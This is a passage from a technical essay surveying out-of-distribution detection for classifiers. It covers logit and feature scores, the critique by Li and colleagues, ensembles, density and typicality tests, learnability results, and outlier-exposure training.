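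A more recent score of this family is LogitGap, from Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. It is the average distance between the top logit and the others. They noticed that relevant images tend to have one tall logit and low ones elsewhere, while the logits of OOD images are flatter. Here are all four scores for three sets of logits:

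| Score | (4, 1, 0) | (−6, −9, −10) | (4, 4, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.936 | 0.936 | 0.495 |
| Maximum logit | 4 | −6 | 4 |
| Energy | 4.07 | −5.93 | 4.70 |
| LogitGap | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 |

If the logits (−6, −9, −10) come from an airplane, the maximum logit and the energy score can reject it, but MSP cannot. Liang and colleagues criticise softmax for discarding the absolute size of the logits, but their own score, LogitGap, also depends only on differences between logits, so it cannot reject the airplane either. With two classes, it ranks inputs exactly as MSP does. Their proof that LogitGap does better requires a softmax temperature above $2(K-1)$, or 1,998 for a classifier with 1,000 classes. The logits (4, 4, 0) might come from a photograph of a cat and a dog. That image is relevant, but MSP is the score most likely to reject it.

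The Mahalanobis score uses the network's features, meaning the list of numbers $e(x)$ that the last hidden layer passes to the output layer. Developers calculate the mean features $\mu_c$ of each class in the training set and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how widely the features spread in each direction. The score is the negative of the squared distance to the nearest class mean, measured in units of that spread:

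$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c \, (e(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (e(x) - \mu_c)$$

Suppose the features have a variance of 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another. An input 2 units from the nearest mean scores −1 if it lies along the first direction and −16 if it lies along the second, where the training data vary much less.

MSP and LogitGap measure how far one class is ahead of the rest, the maximum logit measures the support for the best class, and energy measures the support for all the classes together. The Mahalanobis score measures how unusual the features are. An input can score well on all of these measures without belonging to any class.

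### The argument of Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues think that better formulas can't fix this mismatch. A gate has to determine whether an input comes from outside the training distribution or, for the semantic shifts they care about most, whether it shows something outside the known classes. Scores built on logits instead measure doubt about which known class to choose. That doubt can be high for an ordinary training image with two objects in it and close to zero for an airplane, even when no known class includes airplanes. A gate based on it will therefore wrongly reject some familiar inputs and let some unfamiliar ones through.

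Scores based on a network's features can also fail to detect out-of-distribution inputs, even though features contain more information than the logits. Training on cats and dogs doesn't reward a network for distinguishing airplanes from either, so an airplane and a dog may end up with nearly the same features. No score based on those features can then separate them, and neither can one based on the logits, which the network computes from the features.

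Even when a network's features separate the known classes from a particular kind of out-of-distribution input, only a few of the hundreds of feature dimensions may show the difference. Developers can't tell which ones without examples of those inputs, and a generic measure such as Mahalanobis distance combines the useful dimensions with all the others.

The step about doubt is hard to dispute, and Chow's rule already implies it. The step about training is weaker, because a network may learn a feature even when training does not reward it for doing so, especially if it needs a rich description of the world to separate a thousand classes. Only experiments can show how often the features fail.

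In one case, doubt about the label is also closer to what users want than OOD detection is. When a classifier confidently and correctly labels a cartoon cat as a cat, a gate based on confidence will rightly accept the image. Li and colleagues similarly argue that because designers build networks to keep their predictions the same when appearance changes, it makes little sense to use those predictions to detect such changes.

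### What their tests found

Li and colleagues used ImageNet to study doubt about relevant inputs. Many of its images show several objects, and human annotators had recorded how many labels fit each one. As expected, the models were much less certain about images with several labels. The gate separated these images from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of things outside the 1,000 classes, with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The energy score's tolerance for two-way ties apparently did not prevent this poor result in practice.

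They used Textures, a collection of close-up patterns, to study the opposite error. On its "striped" category, every logit-based score performed at about chance, and a ResNet-50, a standard image network, was often highly confident. ImageNet has a zebra class, so a few striped pictures may have had a correct label, but that would hardly explain the result for the whole category.

They also tested 14 ImageNet models on ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist, a set of photographs of plants and animals. With MSP, the average FPR@95 was 66.5%. The maximum logit, the energy score and entropy (another measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread) all averaged over 60%. For the ResNet-50, replacing MSP with the maximum logit cut the share of textures accepted from 66% to 54% but raised the share of ImageNet-OOD accepted from 77% to 80%.

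The failure is easier to see in small networks. The network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was 95% accurate on those three classes, but barely better than chance at detecting that dogs belonged to none of them. Another network, trained only on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

#### An oracle for the features

To find out whether the features or the formulas caused the failures, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of ImageNet and OOD images labeled by type, then tested it on new examples of both. No real gate has access to such labels. Even the oracle made errors on the harder datasets, and they treat its error rate as the lowest that any feature-based method can reach.

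The Mahalanobis score fell short of even that limit. For each OOD dataset, the researchers applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the features of in-distribution and OOD images together. They kept the number of directions that gave the score its best result. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average across four models, and for the two vision transformers it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But the useful directions differed between datasets. The 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made the score worse at detecting textures and iNaturalist photographs.

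I would treat the oracle as a rough guide, not a strict limit. It is linear, so a more flexible classifier might find differences that it missed. It also uses only the last hidden layer, and earlier layers may keep information that the last one discards. But it might also set the limit too high, because if the two sets of photographs differ in framing or image quality, it can separate them by that difference instead of by relevance.

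Combining the scores did not help much. Li and colleagues summed the normalised MSP and Mahalanobis scores, reasoning that the two might fail on different inputs. The sum did better for some models on textures, but it had no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or iNaturalist. Virtual-logit Matching (ViM), a published method that also combines logits with features, did not consistently beat the simpler scores.

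#### A language test that shows less than it seems to

The results were worst on text. Li and colleagues took BART, a language model that other researchers had trained on Multi-NLI, where the task is to decide whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The model was 96.3% accurate. With sentence pairs from another dataset, SNLI, as the OOD inputs, FPR@95 was between 95.0% and 95.7% for the four scores, which is no better than a gate would do by guessing.

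But SNLI uses the same three labels. Its sentences come from image captions instead of novels and conversations, so they are OOD, but every pair still has a correct label. A gate for relevance should accept these pairs as readily as the Multi-NLI pairs. The other OOD dataset, QNLI, pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia, and the labels fit it much less well. FPR@95 on QNLI ranged from 82.6% to 88.4%, which is still very poor and is better evidence for the argument.

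### Ensembles and Bayesian methods

A single network reports one set of probabilities, however little its training data had to do with the input. A natural remedy is to ask several. An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task, and a Bayesian network, like that of Kristiadi and colleagues, draws its weights from a distribution $q$. Either way, one can measure how much the predictions disagree:

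$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_q[p(y \mid x, \theta)]\big)}_{\text{total doubt}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[H(p(y \mid x, \theta))\big]}_{\text{average doubt of each network}} + \underbrace{I(y; \theta)}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which is zero for a certain prediction and largest when all classes are equally likely. Statisticians call the disagreement term epistemic uncertainty, because it reflects a lack of knowledge that more data could fix. The average doubt is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the input itself. Suppose two networks must classify an airplane as a cat or a dog, and one gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 while the other gives "cat" 0.9. Their average is an even split, which has an entropy of 0.69. Each network alone has an entropy of 0.33, so the remaining 0.37 is disagreement. If both networks assign equal probabilities to a blurred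 cat, the total doubt is the same but there is no disagreement. MSP seems not to distinguish these two cases.

Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty disappears as training data accumulate. With unlimited photographs of cats and dogs, the weights would settle on a single value. Draws from the distribution would then no longer disagree about the airplane, though it would still be neither a cat nor a dog. In their experiment, they trained a Bayesian output layer on fixed ResNet-18 features to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, the distribution over weights narrowed, and out-of-distribution detection worsened until it was close to that of a network with a single set of weights.

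I find this convincing for a Bayesian output layer but less so for whole networks. Two functions can agree on every possible cat and dog photograph and still disagree about airplanes, and no number of those photographs can rule out either function. A distribution over sufficiently flexible networks should therefore keep some disagreement about airplanes, however many cat and dog photographs are added. Real ensembles may not, since networks with the same design and training procedure may well learn the same shortcuts. If they all label the airplane "dog" at 0.98, their disagreement is zero regardless of the amount of data.

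### Are better classifiers better detectors?

The best reply to this argument is a 2021 study that predates it. Vaze and colleagues found that the more accurately a network classifies its known classes, the better it tends to detect new ones. On the usual small benchmarks, where a network is trained on some of a dataset's classes and tested on the rest, the correlation between accuracy and detection AUROC was 0.95.

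They repeated this with ImageNet models of many designs. They took the new classes from a larger version of ImageNet, which arranges its categories in a tree, choosing 1,000 "easy" classes far from the known ones in the tree and 1,000 "hard" classes close to them. The correlation was 0.63 for the easy set and 0.88 for the hard set. Within one family of networks, the ResNets, it was at least 0.99 for both.

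Vaze and colleagues also found that specialised methods had been compared with a poorly trained baseline. Researchers had for years reported that these methods greatly outperformed the MSP baseline, which had an AUROC of 0.577 on the TinyImageNet benchmark. That figure came from networks trained for only 30 passes through the data. Vaze and colleagues trained for 600, added stronger data augmentation and other standard techniques, and used the maximum logit as the score. The AUROC rose to 0.830, compared with 0.793 for the best specialised method.

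Vaze and colleagues first appeal to calibration to explain why accuracy would help. A network is calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at other confidence levels. They argue that the usual training penalty rewards calibration, so more accurate networks should be better calibrated, and a well-calibrated network should have low confidence on a new class. The last step doesn't follow, because calibration only describes how the network performs on inputs from the training distribution, where one of the classes is correct. Every answer is wrong for a new class, and a network can be perfectly calibrated on pets while labeling every airplane as a pet with 98% confidence.

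Their second explanation is better because it describes a mechanism. Each logit is the product of a class's weights and the input's features, so longer feature vectors give larger logits. Lengthening the feature vector lowers the penalty on a training example that the network classifies correctly, but raises it on a difficult example that the network may get wrong. Training therefore pushes easy examples away from the origin and keeps difficult ones near it. When Vaze and colleagues tracked this during training, the features of known classes grew much longer than those of new classes, and vector length alone was a good score. The overall level of the logits is therefore informative, even though the training penalty doesn't explicitly require it to be, and this explains why the maximum logit can beat MSP.

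The mechanism works only if the network treats a new class like a difficult example of an old one. A dog shown to the airplane, cat and truck network may have all the features the network uses to recognize cats, so it doesn't look like a difficult example. Averages can hide cases like this. On CIFAR-10, Vaze and colleagues trained on six classes, tested on the other four and reported an average AUROC of 0.936. Four equally common new classes could produce roughly that average with 0.99 on three of them and 0.77 on the fourth.

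Vaze and colleagues also report results that fit the sceptical view. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with the maximum logit reached only 0.787 on the easy classes and 0.728 on the hard ones. Networks trained on CIFAR-100 were worse at rejecting Gaussian noise (0.735) than CIFAR-10 photographs (0.777). They argue that the problem is ill-posed when there are few known classes. A network that has seen only Labradors and British Shorthairs cannot tell whether a poodle is a new class or another dog. When a network learns 100 species of bird, it is much clearer what counts as a difference between classes.

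That last point partly reconciles the two papers, since the incentive problem is worst with two or three classes and should ease with more. Li and colleagues found much the same trend as their opponents. Across 54 ImageNet models, the AUROC of MSP rose almost linearly with accuracy until accuracy reached about 75%. Above that it varied more, and the largest jump came from models whose pretraining had included images from the same larger collection as the OOD test. They also found that scale alone does not close the gap to the oracle. Even the most accurate models still accept many irrelevant images.

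*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) casts doubt on the trend. It compares 56 versions of one network, the ResNet-50, that were trained in different ways, using 21 detection methods. As accuracy rose, average detection performance across the methods first improved and then declined. The decline was larger for scores based on the network's output than for those based on the geometry of its features. Vaze and colleagues found their correlation near 1 across different models in the ResNet family, so perhaps a larger network improves both accuracy and detection, while some training recipes improve accuracy but make detection worse.

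### Replies since 2025

Later work has mostly refined the argument of Li and colleagues rather than refuted it. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) responds to them by name and calls its own finding complementary. It traces one benchmark's very poor results to the inclusion in the "OOD" set of a class on which the network had trained. Any good gate would have accepted those inputs, since they were relevant, but the benchmark counted each acceptance as an error. Correcting this mistake raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper still finds a gap between an oracle and ordinary detectors on its own data, so the mistake is not the only cause of poor results.

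*MOOD* (2026) makes the same distinction between features that lack the needed information and formulas that use it poorly, but for networks that predict the properties of materials. The comparison is loose because these networks output numbers instead of classes. On three of five tasks, even a detector trained on labelled examples of both kinds of input scored between 0.494 and 0.500, so it found nothing in the features to separate them. On the other two it reached 0.60, while detectors without the labels averaged about 0.52. Even a perfect choice of score would therefore have improved detection very little for these networks.

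*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) offers the most direct support. It tested many detectors on recordings of brain activity, then checked whether they could protect two clinical prediction models by flagging the recordings on which those models fail. Only generative methods, which model the inputs rather than the boundaries between classes, gave any protection. Li and colleagues expect those methods to fail as well, for different reasons.

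## Judging an input by how probable it is

The generative methods that worked on the brain recordings suggest a simple gate. A developer fits a density $p_\theta(x)$ to the training inputs, without their labels, and the gate rejects any input whose density falls below a threshold. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) credits the proposal to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop. The rationale is that the classifier saw few examples in regions of low density, so it has little basis for an answer there.

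A density model also seems to avoid the problem with training on labels, which gives a network no reason to learn what airplanes look like. Training a density model means maximising the average log-likelihood of the examples:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_i)$$

A density model $p_\theta$ can be trained on images of cats and dogs by maximizing the average log-density it assigns to them. A density must integrate to one over the whole input space, so the model can only raise it on cats and dogs by lowering it elsewhere. With unlimited data, the average is highest when $p_\theta$ equals the true density of the training distribution. Such a model should give an airplane a very low density, whether or not airplanes share features with cats.

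### House numbers in a model of animals and vehicles

Nalisnick and colleagues tested this on Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow is an invertible network $f$ that turns an image $x$ into an equally long list of numbers $z$, which should follow a simple distribution $p_z$, usually a standard Gaussian. The density of the image is then

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|,$$

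where the last term, the volume term, corrects for how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. The results are in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values. Lower numbers mean more probable images.

| Glow trained on | Tested on | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | MNIST (digits) | 1.833 |
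| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | SVHN (house numbers) | 2.389 |
| MNIST | MNIST | 1.262 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |

The clothing model assigned higher probability density to digits than to clothes. The gap of 1.125 bits per pixel adds up to 882 bits over 784 pixels, so a typical digit got about $2^{882}$ times the density of a typical piece of clothing. Any threshold that rejected the digits would also reject nearly all the clothes.

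Glow gave the same kind of result when Nalisnick and colleagues trained it on celebrity faces and tested it on house numbers. A model trained on ImageNet assigned much higher likelihood to house numbers than to ImageNet images, and slightly higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The effect runs in one direction, since a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10. It also appeared in two other kinds of generative model: PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, and the variational autoencoder, which generates images from a compressed code.

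Glow assigned house numbers higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference either. House numbers scored much higher than CIFAR-10 on the volume term and slightly lower on the Gaussian term. But they still had higher likelihoods in a version of Glow with the same volume term for every input, so the volume term can't be the only cause.

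For that version, Nalisnick and colleagues derived a formula for the gap, which they admit is a crude approximation. It predicts that if two sets of images have the same mean, the set with the smaller pixel variance gets the higher likelihood, whatever the network's weights. House numbers and CIFAR-10 images have similar means, but the variance of the house numbers, summed over the pixels of each colour channel, is 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. The formula also predicts that fading an image towards grey raises its likelihood, and experiments confirmed this. Images of a single constant colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

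A related explanation, from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson's *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), is that flows mainly learn how neighbouring pixels relate to each other, and much of what they learn applies to all images. A model that has learned to predict a pixel from its neighbours will assign high probability to any smooth image, whatever it shows.

### High density and almost no probability

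Part of the puzzle is a general property of densities in many dimensions. Take a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions, one for each pixel of a digit image. Its log density is

$$\log p(x) = -392 \log(2\pi) - \tfrac{1}{2}\|x\|^2,$$

which is highest at the origin. The squared distance of a sample from the origin is a sum of 784 squares that each average 1, so samples lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{784} = 28$. The standard deviation of that distance is only about 0.7, and nearly every sample falls between 26 and 30. The density at the origin is $e^{392}$, or about $10^{170}$, times the density at distance 28, yet no one will ever draw a sample near the origin. There is far too little room there, because the volume of a thin shell of radius $r$ grows as $r^{783}$.

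A density gate would therefore rate the origin above every real sample. If the Gaussian described images with their average subtracted, the origin would be the average image, a grey blur. The obvious remedy is to test for typicality by rejecting inputs whose log density is either unusually high or unusually low. The typical set is the region that remains, where log density is close to its average.

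Li and colleagues object that typicality depends on which property one measures. The point whose 784 coordinates all equal 1 lies 28 from the origin, which is a typical distance, so a gate based on distance or density accepts it. But the average coordinate of a Gaussian sample is usually within a few hundredths of zero, and this point's average of 1 is 28 standard deviations away. The origin has a typical average, but its distance of 0 is far from typical. Someone has to choose which property to test, because the density doesn't determine which one matters.

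### Why density needs something to compare with

Density also depends on how the data are written down. Suppose an input is a single brightness $x$ between 0 and 1, and relevant inputs have density $p(x) = 2x$, so brighter inputs are more probable. Now store the same brightness as $y = x^4$. The density in the new units is the old one divided by the rate at which $y$ changes with $x$:

$$p_Y(y) = \frac{2x}{4x^3} = \frac{1}{2x^2}$$

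The darker inputs now have the higher density, so a density gate reverses its ranking although the inputs are the same.

If irrelevant inputs are uniform in the original units, with density $q(x) = 1$, their density in the new units is $1/(4x^3)$. The ratio $q/p$ is $1/(2x)$ in both sets of units, because the factor $4x^3$ cancels. The same cancellation happens in any number of dimensions and for any smooth, invertible change of coordinates.

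This ratio is also what a gate needs. Let $\pi$ be the share of irrelevant inputs. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that an input is irrelevant, in terms of the probability of relevance $r(x)$ that was missing from Chow's rule:

$$\frac{1 - r(x)}{r(x)} = \frac{\pi}{1 - \pi} \cdot \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

A density model estimates only $p$, the density of relevant inputs. Thresholding $p$ alone is the right procedure when $q$, the density of irrelevant inputs, is constant. A developer who relies on such a threshold is therefore assuming that irrelevant inputs are spread evenly over the input space, in whatever coordinates they happened to use. That is true of uniform noise but not of images of house numbers.

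Rarity can also mislead even when every input is relevant. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, a model that captures breeds will give each dog about a hundredth of the density it gives a cat. A model of photographs will give a cartoon cat an even lower density.

### When a better density model is a worse detector

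Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which a less accurate density model is better at detecting irrelevant inputs. Relevant inputs come from $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and irrelevant ones from $\mathcal{N}(2,1)$. The density model is a Gaussian with variance 1 and an adjustable mean $\mu$. It is most accurate at $\mu = 0$, where it ranks inputs by their distance from 0 and has an AUROC of 0.855. Moving the mean to −2 makes the model badly wrong but raises the AUROC to 0.921. Detection is best in the limit as $\mu$ goes to minus infinity, where the model's error is infinite and it ranks smaller numbers higher. That ranking is correct because the ratio of the irrelevant density to the relevant one, $q/p = e^{2x-2}$, increases with $x$.

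The example makes density look somewhat worse than it is. If the irrelevant inputs had come from $\mathcal{N}(-2,1)$, the "best" detector would have scored 0.079, while the accurate model would still have scored 0.855. For an equal mixture of the two irrelevant distributions, the accurate model is the best possible detector. Density is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which side the irrelevant inputs will fall on, but a poor one for someone who does.

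Li and colleagues found the same tension in three larger experiments:

- They fitted a mixture of Gaussians, one for each class, to a ResNet-50's features of ImageNet photographs. This is the model behind the Mahalanobis score. As they replaced the fitted covariance step by step with the identity matrix, the model described the features less well, and its AUROC against ImageNet-OOD rose at every step.
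- They trained RealNVP flows of several sizes on celebrity faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The flows with the lowest likelihoods detected poorly, but beyond a certain point higher likelihood went with worse detection.
- They scored images with the loss of a diffusion transformer, a model that learns to remove noise from images, trained on ImageNet. It did reasonably well at detecting iNaturalist photographs and failed catastrophically on Textures. The model could often restore noisy pictures of textures accurately, although it had never trained on them.

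The diffusion result is weaker evidence about density itself, because the loss only approximates a bound on the likelihood and this model works on compressed images. It does show that an excellent image generator can be poor at filtering a classifier's inputs, since a model that can restore any natural-looking image will also restore ones irrelevant to the classifier.

### Likelihood ratios and typicality tests

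Since the gate needs a ratio, one repair is to supply a second density as its numerator or denominator. Results from Nalisnick and colleagues show why this could work. The clothing model gives digits 1.833 bits per dimension, but a model trained on digits gives them 1.262, so comparing the two models would favour "digit" by about 448 bits per image. This requires knowing in advance that the irrelevant inputs will be digits.

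Published methods use a more general stand-in. *Revealing the Distributional Vulnerability of Discriminators by Implicit Generators* (2021) describes two of them. Ren and colleagues correct for background statistics, assuming that relevant and irrelevant images differ mainly in the foreground. Serrà and colleagues correct for image complexity, so that smooth pictures don't score well just for being smooth. They assume that irrelevant images resemble images in general once complexity is taken into account. Choi, Yoon and colleagues report in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) that methods which train on perturbed copies of the data as artificial outliers fail on certain datasets. They instead extract a ratio from a single generative model, without outliers or extra training, and claim better results than earlier methods.

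Zhang and Wischik argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that the likelihood ratio was the principled method from the start, rather than a fix, and that its versions differ only in their proxy for the distribution of irrelevant inputs. That seems right, though the difficulty then lies in choosing the proxy. A ratio is the best possible test when irrelevant inputs follow its proxy, but this isn't guaranteed for any other distribution.

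Typicality tests avoid specifying an irrelevant distribution, but they still assume something about it. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) suggest that the mismatch between high density and typicality may explain the failures, and they build an outlier test on this idea. A test based only on density can catch irrelevant inputs whose density is unusually high or low, but it will accept any whose density matches that of ordinary inputs.

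Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, doubt this explanation and attribute the high densities to errors in the fitted models. They argue that house numbers could have high density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution only if that distribution could produce them. Nobody expects a process that yields photographs of animals and vehicles to produce a house number, even after infinitely many draws. A perfect model would therefore give house numbers a density of zero, and a simple density gate would catch them all.

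Even tiny errors of this kind can ruin detection. Imagine a model that assigns 99% of its probability to a perfect description of CIFAR-10 and the other 1% to a good model of house numbers. The misplaced 1% would worsen its CIFAR-10 score by about 0.000005 bits per dimension, too little to notice. Yet the model would give house numbers about 2.06 bits per dimension, far better than the 3.46 that Glow gave CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues are probably right about the cause, but standard training does almost nothing to remove the error.

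Some recent papers report better results from using a classifier's features instead of pixels. In *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) measure how much a new input would add to the diversity of each class's features. They report that their score often does best in comparisons with 11 others on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, even when computed from 1% of the training data. In its exact form, the score for each class depends on the input only through its average squared cosine similarity to the training examples. A kernel density estimate also works by averaging a similarity over the data, although Pasarkar and Dieng say their score needs no density model. Because the score is computed on features, it also shares the limits of the Mahalanobis score.

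### What no gate can do

Zhang and colleagues also prove that if a gate scores one input at a time and different inputs can share a score, there is always some other distribution that the gate detects no better than chance. This is true even of a gate with perfect knowledge of the relevant distribution. They prove this by shifting probability among inputs with the same score, which changes the distribution of inputs but not the distribution of scores. For example, if the training distribution is a fair die, every face has probability 1/6. A loaded die that always lands on six gets the same scores, so the AUROC is 0.5.

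This matters less for judging relevance than it first appears, because an input from an unusual source can still be relevant. A six is a valid roll of a fair die, and the output of a source that produces only one kind of cat is still a cat. The theorem becomes a practical problem when relevant and irrelevant inputs get the same score, as happens when a network labels airplanes as dogs with high confidence.

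Zhang and colleagues also show that if the irrelevant distribution can produce some of the same inputs as the relevant one, every test will make some errors.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), by Fang, Li and colleagues, extends their 2022 paper *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* and examines what an algorithm can learn from relevant examples alone. It defines the problem as learnable if one algorithm, given more and more data, approaches the lowest error possible for its family of rules, and does so at a guaranteed rate for every combination of relevant and irrelevant data under consideration.

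If every combination is allowed, the problem is not learnable for any family of rules that offers a real choice between accepting and rejecting. Overlap between relevant and irrelevant inputs is enough to make it unlearnable. Suppose one kind of blurred image makes up 10% of relevant inputs and 30% of irrelevant ones. The gate should accept these images if 1% of all inputs are irrelevant, but reject them if half are. The training data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can determine from them which rule is correct.

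Even without overlap, the family of rules may be too simple to separate every possible set of relevant inputs from every possible set of irrelevant ones. Fang and colleagues prove that learning fails if the family has a finite VC dimension, its rules can accept unlimited numbers of inputs, and every input has at least one rule that rejects it. VC dimension is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. A finite VC dimension makes learning possible in ordinary classification, and standard neural networks generally have one. The results for AUROC are similar.

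### Where learning is possible

For fully connected ReLU networks and data without overlap, Fang and colleagues show that a large enough network can learn the task if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about $10^{1888}$ possible digit images. If irrelevant inputs could be any images outside the relevant set, a learner might have to see a large part of the relevant set before it could safely accept the rest, so the theorem is of little practical help.

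Restricting the irrelevant data helps more. If the input space is bounded and there are only finitely many possible relevant distributions, the problem is learnable exactly when, for each relevant distribution, a single rule can come close to the best possible performance both on it and on every irrelevant distribution that might accompany it. The problem is also learnable when relevant and irrelevant inputs together fill a region of finite size, with no part nearly empty, and some rule of limited complexity separates them perfectly. A part of the region where no relevant examples turn up must then belong to the irrelevant inputs.

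The most intuitive case is far OOD data, where irrelevant inputs are at least some fixed distance from relevant ones. As training examples accumulate, every relevant input gains a close neighbour among them, while irrelevant inputs remain at least that fixed distance away. Fang and colleagues note that a gate based on distance to the nearest neighbours can learn this case, provided the input space is closed and bounded and the known classes are themselves learnable.

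All these results concern guarantees that hold at a single rate for every allowed distribution. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) lets the amount of data needed depend on the distribution, and several of the negative results then become positive. Under either standard, near OOD data remain difficult if they overlap with the relevant data. For example, some photographs of wolves could equally well be photographs of dogs. Fang and colleagues leave open when detection is feasible in such cases.

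## Training a "none of the above" answer

A density model learns only from relevant inputs, so using one as a gate requires an assumption about the irrelevant ones. A more direct approach is to collect some irrelevant inputs and train the classifier to reject them. *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"* (Bromley and Denker, 1993) applied this idea to digit recognition, and Goodfellow and colleagues later used "rubbish" for inputs that belong to no class.

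Researchers call such a collection an outlier set and mostly use it in one of two ways. They either give the network an extra output that means "none of these", or keep the K original outputs and train the network to spread its probability evenly over them when the input is an outlier.

### A background class

The extra output is called a background class. Relevant examples keep their labels, every outlier gets the label K + 1, and training minimises the usual penalty on both:

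$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P}\big[-\log \hat p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\big[-\log \hat p_{K+1}(x)\big]$$

$\hat p$ is the network's output, P is the distribution of relevant examples, Q is the distribution of the outlier set, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to the outliers. With $\lambda = 1$, training treats relevant inputs and outliers as equally common.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what an ideal network with unlimited data would learn from this. Its outputs are

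$$\hat p_k(x) = r(x)\, p_k(x) \ \text{ for } k \le K, \qquad \hat p_{K+1}(x) = 1 - r(x),$$

where $r(x)$ is again the probability that $x$ is relevant and $p_k(x)$ is the probability of class $k$ if it is. A gate can recover $r(x)$ by subtracting the background output from one. It can also use the largest of the K class outputs, which equals $r(x) \max_k p_k(x)$. Chow's rule needs exactly this product once some inputs are irrelevant.

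$r(x)$ is correct only for the mixture of inputs used in training. A developer can adjust it for a different share of outliers. Suppose half the training inputs were outliers and the network gives some input $r = 0.5$. If only 1% of inputs are irrelevant in use, the odds that this one is irrelevant fall from 1:1 to 1:99, and $r$ rises to 0.99. The developer can't correct for a badly chosen outlier set in this way, because the network has learned how relevant inputs differ from Q, and the irrelevant inputs it receives later may differ from relevant ones in other ways.

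### Equal probabilities for outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced the other approach in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018). Outlier Exposure keeps the K outputs and changes the penalty on outliers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P}\big[-\log \hat p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \hat p_k(x)\Big]$$

The second term is smallest when every class gets a probability of 1/K. With ten classes, its value for an outlier is then 2.30. It rises to 4.15 if the network gives one class 0.91 and the others 0.01 each. After training, the gate is the classifier's confidence. Hendrycks and colleagues recommended using a large and varied set of natural images as outliers, hoping it would represent natural images in general.

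Dhamija, Günther and Boult proposed two related losses in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018). Their Entropic Open-Set loss also pushes the network towards equal probabilities on outliers. The Objectosphere loss adds a condition on the size of the network's response. The documentation of Ludwig, an open-source machine-learning library, applies that condition to the length $\|z\|$ of the list of logits:

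$$\text{relevant: } -\log \hat p_y + \max(0,\, \xi - \|z\|)^2 \qquad\quad \text{outlier: } \sum_k \hat p_k \log \hat p_k + \zeta \|z\|^2$$

By default, $\xi$ is 10 and $\zeta$ is 0.1. Training penalises a relevant example if its logit vector is shorter than 10, and shrinks an outlier's logits towards zero. Softmax turns ten logits of 100 and ten logits of 0 into the same equal probabilities, but only the zeros minimise the Objectosphere loss for an outlier. A gate can then use the length of the logit vector as a score.

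Ludwig's developers include a small test with four clusters of relevant points and two of outliers. An ordinary classifier had a confidence of 0.741 on the outliers. The Entropic Open-Set loss lowered this to 0.273 and Objectosphere to 0.363. The logits of relevant points and outliers had lengths of 8.8 and 5.4 with ordinary training, 6.3 and 0.6 with the entropic loss, and 13.8 and 2.4 with Objectosphere. The entropic loss separated the lengths well even though it has no term for doing so. Both outlier clusters are labeled as background, so the test doesn't show how either loss handles a new kind of outlier.

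### What the methods have in common

Bitterwolf and colleagues compared these methods with a binary discriminator, a single-output network trained to distinguish relevant examples from outliers. The discriminator's ideal output is $r(x)$, which a background class also provides.

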